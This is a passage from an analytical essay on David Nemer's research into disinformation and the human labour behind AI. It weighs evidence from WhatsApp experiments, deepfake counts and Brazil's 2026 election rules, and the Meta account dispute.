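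### The workers behind AI

Nemer's other main argument of 2025 is about the people who make AI systems work. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) reject the common description of AI as autonomous and self-sufficient. André Sobral is a sociologist who was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Virginia, according to DTD Lab's *Technology & Disinformation*. He and Nemer apply to AI the concept of heteromation, which Nemer and Marks had used to describe the work in the WhatsApp groups.

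They discuss three main kinds of work. Data annotators label the examples a model learns from, content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and fact-checkers decide whether claims are true. For self-driving cars, annotators mark the pedestrians and road signs in huge numbers of images, and engineers train the software until it can mark new images in the same way. In moderation, people's earlier decisions about false posts can serve as training examples, but people may still have to judge posts that are difficult for the software to classify.

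Companies such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen organise this labour and, Nemer and Sobral argue, also hide it. Software manages the workers, so customers rarely deal with them, and the culture around AI credits the machine with the result. The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, a short notice about the article, quotes their view that such labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". They argue that global inequality keeps this work cheap and stories about automation keep it out of sight, and they reject the idea that companies are only filling temporary gaps in the technology.

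This use of heteromation differs a little from the original. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, Ekbia and Nardi emphasised systems that push critical tasks onto their end users, whereas most annotators work on a product that somebody else will use. The hidden workers in Nemer's research on WhatsApp produced and spread disinformation, while some of those in the AI article are trying to remove it.

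"Autonomous" may be the wrong word if it means that a system never needed people, but not if it means that the system works without help. A car that crosses a city by itself is autonomous in the latter sense, even if thousands of people labelled its training images. Nemer and Sobral attack the former sense. The distinction matters for responsibility. If people think a moderation system can identify falsehoods without being taught, they will not ask who taught it, what those people earned or whether they understood Brazilian politics.

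Nemer and Sobral conclude that any AI ethics framework must begin with recognition and fair treatment of these workers. By their standard, a system that detected election disinformation accurately and treated every party equally would still fail if the moderators behind it were underpaid. Someone could agree that the moderators deserve better without agreeing that ethics must start there. For example, a voter whose candidate is the target of a deepfake has a complaint that does not depend on anyone's working conditions.

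One objection is that newer AI systems need less of this labour for each task. Older moderation software needed many labelled examples of each kind of violation, but a current language model can apply a written policy to a post it has never seen. Models can also grade each other's answers, work that annotators used to do. If this continues, "deeply reliant" will become a less accurate description.

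Nemer and Sobral could reasonably reply that total labour can grow even while labour per task falls, if companies use AI for far more tasks. They could add that people still have to write the policy, handle appeals and check whether the model interprets slang or a minority language correctly. These replies support the claim that some human work remains, but they do not show that the amount is still large. To settle that, someone would have to count the hours of human work behind comparable tasks over several years. The objection weakens the ethical claim less, because having fewer workers doesn't justify treating them worse.

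### What happened when people cut back on WhatsApp

Nemer blames platforms both for profiting from harmful content and for exposing people to it. In November 2025, he shared a Reuters report that Meta had projected 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The report is good evidence that Meta can earn money from harmful content, but it covers advertisements, not false stories forwarded in WhatsApp groups. The claim about exposure is easier to test, because researchers can pay people to use a platform less and see what changes.

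Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment with more than 700 Brazilian WhatsApp users before the 2022 presidential election. They randomly selected some participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to open such files by hand, and monitored whether they complied. They chose multimedia because most misinformation on WhatsApp takes that form. After the vote, they showed participants four true and four false headlines and asked which they had seen and which they believed.

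Participants who had switched off multimedia recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. If recall followed a bell curve, this would move an average person to about the 35th percentile. They also recalled fewer true headlines, but that drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at telling true from false, and the researchers found no change in political polarisation or wellbeing.

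The average combines two opposite results. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse. The heavy users most resemble the members of Nemer's groups, so their improvement gives some support to his view that the groups distort what people believe. The result for light users is a reason not to apply the same remedy to everybody. Perhaps they lost some useful news and had not been receiving much disinformation in the first place.

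Ventura and Tucker thought the first experiment was too small to detect modest effects, so they and three other researchers ran a larger one before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. In their slides *Deactivation Experiments*, Ventura and Tucker (2025) report a final sample of 2,220 people, with 825 in Brazil, 742 in South Africa and 653 in India. For four weeks, some participants avoided multimedia and others limited their total time on WhatsApp, while the comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. The daily time limit was five minutes according to the slides, but ten according to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*.

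As before, cutting back on WhatsApp reduced participants' exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion, but they also saw less political news. It did not change their political attitudes or how accurately they judged headlines. This time they reported feeling better, especially if they replaced WhatsApp with offline activities.

These experiments support the first half of Nemer's causal claim, that WhatsApp exposes people to false content they would otherwise miss. They count against the stronger idea that this exposure quickly changes what most people believe, and make it harder to accept his statement that the 2018 network "undeniably" helped Bolsonaro win. But a few weeks away from WhatsApp might not undo beliefs that formed over years, and participants' relatives and neighbours still used it and could repeat a rumour in person. The researchers also asked about election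 stories. Rosa can keep her child at home because of a message she only half believes, so an experiment on belief would miss some of the harm Nemer describes.

Ventura and Tucker list experiments in which researchers replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, or removed reshared posts, and also found no effect on political attitudes. These results count against the expectation that algorithmic reform will change how people vote. Nemer's case for transparency can still hold, because the public may have a right to know how a feed works even if it changes few votes.

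### Other poor communities

Nemer writes that the same pattern appears in South African townships, informal settlements in India and low-income neighbourhoods in the United States, but he offers no figures for these places. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) is the closest test of part of the claim. Gondwe analysed 22,384 messages by 6,283 users in 47 politically active groups between February and June 2024.

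Gondwe found several prominent deepfakes. One showed the US president, Joe Biden, threatening sanctions if the ruling African National Congress won, another showed Donald Trump endorsing the new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, and a third showed the rapper Eminem supporting the Economic Freedom Fighters. Just three members who belonged to more than one group spread the Trump video from a group of more than 500 people to five others. Messages often spread when an administrator or a very active member posted them. Members often dismissed fact-checks as propaganda or foreign interference.

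This is close to what Nemer saw in Brazil in 2018, where trusted members carried material between groups and doubters met hostility. AI supplied new material to a similar network. Gondwe did not establish that anyone had paid the people who spread it, and cautions that the data cannot directly measure trust or show that the videos changed votes. The AI tool that first classified the messages also depended on people, which makes it a clear example of Nemer and Sobral's argument. Nobody had properly validated it for African languages, so bilingual coders checked its classifications and corrected them where necessary.

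The study gives less support to Nemer's claims about poverty. Gondwe chose groups for their political activity and did not sample townships or ask about data plans. The reach of the videos is also uncertain. Gondwe's figure of 173,000 viewers for the Eminem video is an upper limit based on the combined membership of the groups where it circulated. Forty-seven groups of around 1,000 people could not hold that many, so the estimate must include groups outside the sample. Gondwe also does not report what share of the false messages used AI, so it is unclear whether the deepfakes were typical.

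Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, concludes that cheapfakes are still more common than deepfakes in the Global South. In Namibia, for example, people used cheapfakes to question whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now the president, was fit for office as a woman. Van Damme's conclusion fits Nemer's list from Rio and the Brazilian evidence from 2024, but it rests largely on the judgment of Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, who directs the Tech Global Institute, rather than on a count of both kinds of fake.

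The figures that Van Damme does cite are consistent with this. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections, though fact-checkers cannot see most of what circulates on WhatsApp. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation, found only 215 cases of AI-generated election content in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. India and the United States had 30 each, while Mozambique and Mauritania were among the countries with the fewest. Van Damme notes that low counts may partly reflect thin press coverage and limited internet access. Researchers may therefore be least likely to find false messages in the places where Nemer would expect them to do the most damage.

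## Platforms, the Electoral Court and the general election of 2026

Nemer's fieldwork is about the people who make, pass on and receive false messages, but his March 2025 essay for the website Tech Policy Press is about the companies that carry them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Threats to Democracy in Brazil*, he describes how digital monopolies fuel inequality, precarious labour and disinformation. He calls this technofeudalism, a term that compares large technology companies to feudal lords. Like a lord who took part of the harvest from people who had to farm his land, a platform company sets the terms for people who have to sell, work and campaign on its platform, and takes a share of the money and the data.

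Nemer argues that democracy loses its foundation if companies such as X, Meta and Google can ignore judicial rulings and manipulate political debate. He says this puts accountability, transparency and equal representation at risk. His reasoning is presumably that voters cannot vote out a company's owner, so they can control the company only through laws that judges enforce. They would lose that control if the company could choose whether to obey a judge.

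The dispute between X and the Supreme Court is the obvious test of this claim. In 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, refused orders from Justice Alexandre de Moraes to block certain accounts, and called the orders censorship. X then closed its Brazilian office, leaving the court with no legal representative to hold responsible. On 30 August Moraes ordered the whole platform blocked in Brazil. X returned on 8 October, after blocking the accounts, naming a representative and paying its fines.

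X did ignore judicial rulings, but only for a few months, and it lost. The case is better evidence that a company will try to defy a court than that it will succeed. Blocking WhatsApp would be a much harder decision, though, because so many Brazilians depend on it. A company can also defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it, as Google did in 2024 when it stopped taking election advertising rather than keep the archive that the TSE required.

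### New duties for platforms

Under Brazil's internet law of 2014, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed this protection. Just Security, an American legal analysis site, calls the new approach "constitutional immediacy", meaning that platforms must act without waiting for a judge when content poses a systemic threat to democracy. A presidential decree followed in May 2026. *In Brazil's Runoff, Lula Faces Bolsonaro, Trump—and Big Tech* (Arnaudo, 2026) explains that the resulting rules took effect in July. Platforms are now liable if they fail to act on illegal content after someone notifies them. They also have a duty of care to limit its spread, and the national data protection agency can investigate them.

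The TSE had already imposed similar duties for election content in 2024. Its Resolution 23.755, of March 2026, kept the ban on deepfakes and the duty to disclose AI use, and expanded platforms' liability for failing to remove AI content that is unlabeled or otherwise breaks the rules. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, describe two larger changes.

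From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, one rule bans publishing AI-generated content that features candidates or public figures. A flat ban makes some sense because a fake that appears two days before an election leaves little time for a complaint, a ruling and a correction. The ban does not help with a file of uncertain origin, such as the Fortaleza recording of 2024.

The other change is that the 2026 rules bind the companies that provide AI, while the 2024 rules covered how campaigns could use chatbots. The companies' AI services may not rank or recommend candidates, express an electoral preference, produce nude or sexual images of candidates, or generate content that amounts to political violence against women. This partly addresses the problem of the fake pictures of Tabata Amaral, because it puts a duty on the maker of the tool as well as on whoever posts the picture.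 But Michelotti and Dourado point out that apps used to "undress" people in photographs often come from small companies with no representative in Brazil, and the resolution does not deal with these.

### Dona Maria

Dona Maria is an AI-generated character on Instagram, an elderly Black woman who complains about food prices and blames Lula. Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, a 37-year-old Uber driver from the countryside of Rio de Janeiro state, makes her videos with Google's AI tools for about $4 each. Dias (2026), in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation*, reports that one video passed 8 million views and that at least 12 passed a million. Most of the comments came from people who seemed to think she was real. Women like her largely supported Lula, and both sides expected them to matter in October.

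In late April, three parties from Lula's coalition asked the TSE to suspend the profile for early campaigning and for not clearly disclosing the use of AI. The case went to Justice Estela Aranha, a specialist in digital law. Taken literally, the 2024 definition of a deepfake includes Dona Maria, because it covers the use of software to create the image or voice of a fictitious person. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser told Dias that the illegality was "evident" and that the ban applies to everyone, not only candidates and parties. But Dias reports that the court had not settled whether every realistic AI creation counts or only content intended to mislead. Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, of the research institute IRIS, therefore expected judges to disagree, as they had in 2024.

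A fake video of Lula has a victim, and someone can check whether he said the words. Dona Maria impersonates nobody, and much of what she says is opinion that any real voter could lawfully post, but she gives the false impression that a woman of her age, race and income holds these opinions. A definition of deepfakes broad enough to cover her would also cover an obviously animated character in an advertisement, while one limited to real people would leave Santos free to continue. A label seems the better remedy because it corrects the false impression, but the deepfake ban applies even to labelled content.

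Santos also only partly fits Nemer's account of 2018. He said he had no electoral purpose, and Dias describes a small business rather than a campaign operation. Instagram paid him around $200 a month, and he sold a $20 course that taught people to make similar characters and remove the watermarks that identify AI video. His videos did not need a Bolso-army to carry them from group to group. "Topics that spark social outrage, the algorithm delivers," he told BBC Brasil. This is one creator's theory of how Instagram works, but Nemer proposed the same theory about ranked feeds in 2022. The payments also tie a platform's money to political content more directly than anything Nemer found on WhatsApp.

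Large pro-Lula pages made their own Dona Maria, who said she had been deceived about Bolsonaro. By mid-May their best-known attempt had about 2,000 likes. The technology was much the same, so the difference must lie in the audience, the message, the timing or the feed. César (2026), in *IA amplia escala das campanhas, mas não é atalho para vencer eleição*, reports a political scientist's similar view that AI makes campaigns cheaper but that more content does not help a candidate without more reach and engagement.

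### What researchers counted in 2026

The most detailed figures come from VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa and an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas. Between 16 August and 28 September, the researchers collected 1,941 suspicious items about the election. They ran 972 of them through three detection tools and then judged the results themselves. Bezerra (2026) reports in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* that they confirmed AI in 920 items and classified 554 of these as deepfakes. The most common types included fake journalists reading false news and fabricated celebrity endorsements of candidates.

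VigIA's total of 554 cases in six weeks is about seven times DFRLab's 78 from 2024, but the two counts are not comparable. The elections were of different kinds, and VigIA tested the files themselves rather than searching for mentions of deepfakes. VigIA started from items that already looked suspicious, so its figures don't measure what share of all election content used AI. It also counted only fakes of real people as deepfakes, which would leave out Dona Maria. Even so, its total is far more than the isolated cases that researchers described in 2024, and about half of the suspicious items were still untested.

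Candidates and parties published only 29 of the 554 deepfakes. Ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, published the other 525. Official campaign accounts published about a quarter of all 920 AI items, or roughly 225, so about one in eight of their AI items was a deepfake, compared with about three in four for everybody else. Candidates and parties failed to label 75 items, about a third of their total, while other accounts failed to label about two thirds of theirs.

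This is what one would expect if the rules worked on candidates, who could lose their candidacies, but hardly at all on others. It isn't proof, because campaigns might avoid deepfakes for fear of embarrassment or leave them to supporters. VigIA's categories cannot separate independent supporters from people a campaign pays, and Nemer could not fully answer the same question about the Influencers of 2018.

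Promoting a candidate was the most common purpose of the material, at 45 percent, while attacks and humour each made up about a quarter. Lula appeared in 379 items, and Flávio Bolsonaro, a rival candidate, senator and son of Jair Bolsonaro, appeared in 190. A third of the items with Lula attacked his candidacy, whereas 40 percent of those with Flávio Bolsonaro supported his. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026) describes an earlier count, which also found that Lula was the main target before the campaign officially began.

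Resolution 23.755 prohibits AI tools from suggesting candidates. In a Projeto Brief survey published in May, 62.9 percent of respondents said they would consider asking an AI tool about candidates, according to *Como combater a desinformação eleitoral na era da IA*, a notice from Abraji, Brazil's association of investigative journalists. In September, Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, reported on a study that found the tools did suggest candidates. The study covered 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Google's AI Mode.

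The prohibition is harder to apply than it looks. If a voter asks which candidate promises to cut a certain tax, an accurate answer may contain only one name. Calling that a recommendation would be strange, but a long conversation in which the voter first lists several preferences could have much the same effect as a recommendation. Michelotti and Dourado note that the resolution does not define "chatbot" or "generative AI". A finding that tools suggest candidates also does not show that voters follow the suggestion.

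### Meta and Lula's campaign

The largest dispute of the campaign was over a blocked Instagram account and had little to do with synthetic content. On 23 September, less than two weeks before the first round, Meta blocked the account of Lula's campaign. It restored the account on 29 September without explanation, Arnaudo writes. Bolsonaro then led the first round with 47 percent to Lula's 45, and Lula's campaign accused Meta of interfering in the election. Meta called the allegations "simply false".

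More evidence appeared before the runoff. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo obtained internal messages showing that Meta's staff knew the restrictions on Instagram were hurting Lula, according to Morales (2026), in *Meta Messages Admit Lula Account Curbs*. Meta blamed technical faults. CTRL+Z, a nonprofit co-founded by Dias that monitors technology companies, collected users' reports and concluded that Meta seemed to discriminate systematically against left-wing posts. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation on 14 October and sued Meta a week later. They asked for more human moderators, a way for users to have a person review a decision, and a daily fine of R$500,000 for each account taken offline.

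There is little dispute that Meta restricted Lula's reach, but it is unclear whether it did so deliberately. The internal messages show that employees knew about the harm, but they could have been slow to fix an accidental fault. CTRL+Z relied on people who came forward, and left-wing users may have been more willing to do so once the story was in the news. In *Meta*, a commentary published in December, Goes (2026) argues that there was interference and that it favoured Bolsonaro, but accepts that outsiders do not know how the algorithm weighs posts. Meta said that its faults had affected both sides. Settling this would require Meta's own records of the reach of each campaign's posts before, during and after the faults.

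Goes reports that the TSE asked Meta for a response on 10 October and later prohibited it from limiting the reach of content about either candidate. When the court made its first request, the account had been back for 11 days and the first round was over.

Nemer commented on the election in an interview published six days after the runoff. In *Brasil*, an explainer for the Uruguayan newspaper *la diaria*, Revetria (2026) quotes him as saying that campaigns now take place on social media as well as in the street. Revetria describes alleged faults at Meta, AI videos and the organised use of messaging apps, and writes that Nemer proposed looking at the human infrastructure to understand what had happened. Nemer also moderated three online discussions about the election, announced in DTD Lab's *Brazil Votes* (2026).

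The Meta case bears on Nemer's view that rules are weak without the companies' commitment, although this application goes beyond what he says in the quoted interview. Courts and prosecutors acted, and Meta had to answer them. But Meta made the decision that mattered before the first round, alone and within a day, and the legal response came weeks later. Because no ruling existed yet, this was less serious than ignoring one, but it may be the more common problem, since a company can do it without defying anybody.

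### Objections to the court's role

Many critics of the TSE say it restricts speech. Musk and the Trump administration accused Moraes, who led the court in 2022, of censorship, and right-wing outlets made the same accusation about the lawsuit over Dona Maria. IRIS, the free-expression group Artigo 19 and other organisations supported regulation but raised a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss. They warned that unclear criteria could lead to excessive litigation against individuals for legitimate expression. If judges disagree about what a deepfake is, someone who posts an AI caricature of a politician cannot know whether they are breaking the law.

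Moraes replies that the constitution protects democratic institutions as well as speech, and that platforms which do nothing leave those institutions exposed to hate speech and coordinated attacks. This argument holds for a call to storm Congress, but it is much weaker for an invented grandmother's angry complaints about food prices.

Liability can also make platforms remove too much. If they risk a penalty for every illegal post they leave up, but little for taking down a lawful one, they will tend to remove doubtful posts. In 2026, prosecutors were suing Meta for blocking accounts arbitrarily only three months after the new liability rules took effect. Meta blamed a technical fault, and nobody has shown that the rules caused the blocks. The prosecutors' demands for human review and explanations would still help to counter the incentive to remove too much.

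Another objection is that the court is the wrong body for the job. Kaiser (2026), in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, argues that a written ban is not enough when content circulates faster than the electoral courts can respond. Michelotti and Dourado add that the rules are written by a small group of judges, some of whom also sit on the Supreme Court, with limited technical expertise, a short consultation period and no authority outside elections. They argue that the resulting system reacts to cases and leaves little room for prevention. According to Dias, members of the court privately admitted that the rules were insufficient for 2026.

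The best reply is that no one else was making rules. The general AI bill had passed the Senate in late 2024 but was stuck in the lower house, where the technology industry lobbied against it. The court also updates its rules every two years, which is fast for a legal institution. Michelotti and Dourado accept much of this and want Congress to share the work. They overstate their case a little when they call the 2024 election "packed" with AI misinformation, because the researchers who counted it found much less than they had expected. VigIA's 2026 figures have strengthened the objection about capacity since they wrote. Even if the court could process all 525 deepfakes from ordinary users in six weeks, it would first have to identify who had posted many of them.

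In 2026 the court had a new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, a Bolsonaro appointee who had voted in 2025 to keep the platforms' legal protection. Observers expected the court to tolerate more far-right rhetoric under him. Its order that Meta stop limiting content about either candidate shows that a court with a president more protective of speech may still intervene, in this case to keep content up.

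### Old networks and a new one

The older networks remained important alongside AI. In July, Caniato's *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão* (2026) reported Lupa's finding that WhatsApp, which is fast and hard to trace, helps spread rumours already circulating on other networks. Deutsche Welle's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026) explains that a message from an acquaintance carries more weight than official campaign material. Both points match Nemer's account of 2018.

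The philosopher Marcos Nobre led a study of what he calls the Bolsonarist digital party, an online organisation that does a party's work of electing candidates and setting the agenda. In *Mesmo com 'Exército' de Janones, esquerda não se equipara à força digital*, an interview by Tavares (2026) for BBC News Brasil, Nobre said that the left had nothing comparable, not even the "army" of online supporters associated with the politician André Janones. If he is right, the digital party is a more permanent version of the infrastructure that Nemer saw assembled for one campaign.

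But Bolsonaro's lead of more than 2 million votes in the first round frightened the left into organising quickly. *Spooked by Bolsonaro, Brazil's left takes to social media and the streets* (Hughes, 2026) calls the response an unprecedented engagement in digital activism. Three weeks later, Lula won the runoff by 51.79 percent to 48.21. He said in his victory speech that social media must be regulated, though *Lula Vows to Regulate Social Media Giants* (Morales, 2026) notes that he offered no bill or date. *How Lula's army beat the algorithm* (Burocco, 2026) credits the digital campaign with showing what popular mobilisation can do, and warns of the dangers of fighting the far right on its own terms.

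Organised networks can also carry true content, so being organised does not by itself make Lula's supporters a human infrastructure of misinformation. Nor does the vote prove that the mobilisation worked. About 8 percent of first-round voters had chosen other candidates, and Lula may have been the second choice of most of them.

Nemer's work suggests that new tools mainly serve existing networks. These events support a weaker version of that idea. Established groups still had the advantage on WhatsApp, where somebody has to pass each message on. On Instagram, a man with no known network behind him reached millions with a character he had invented, because the feed distributed his posts.
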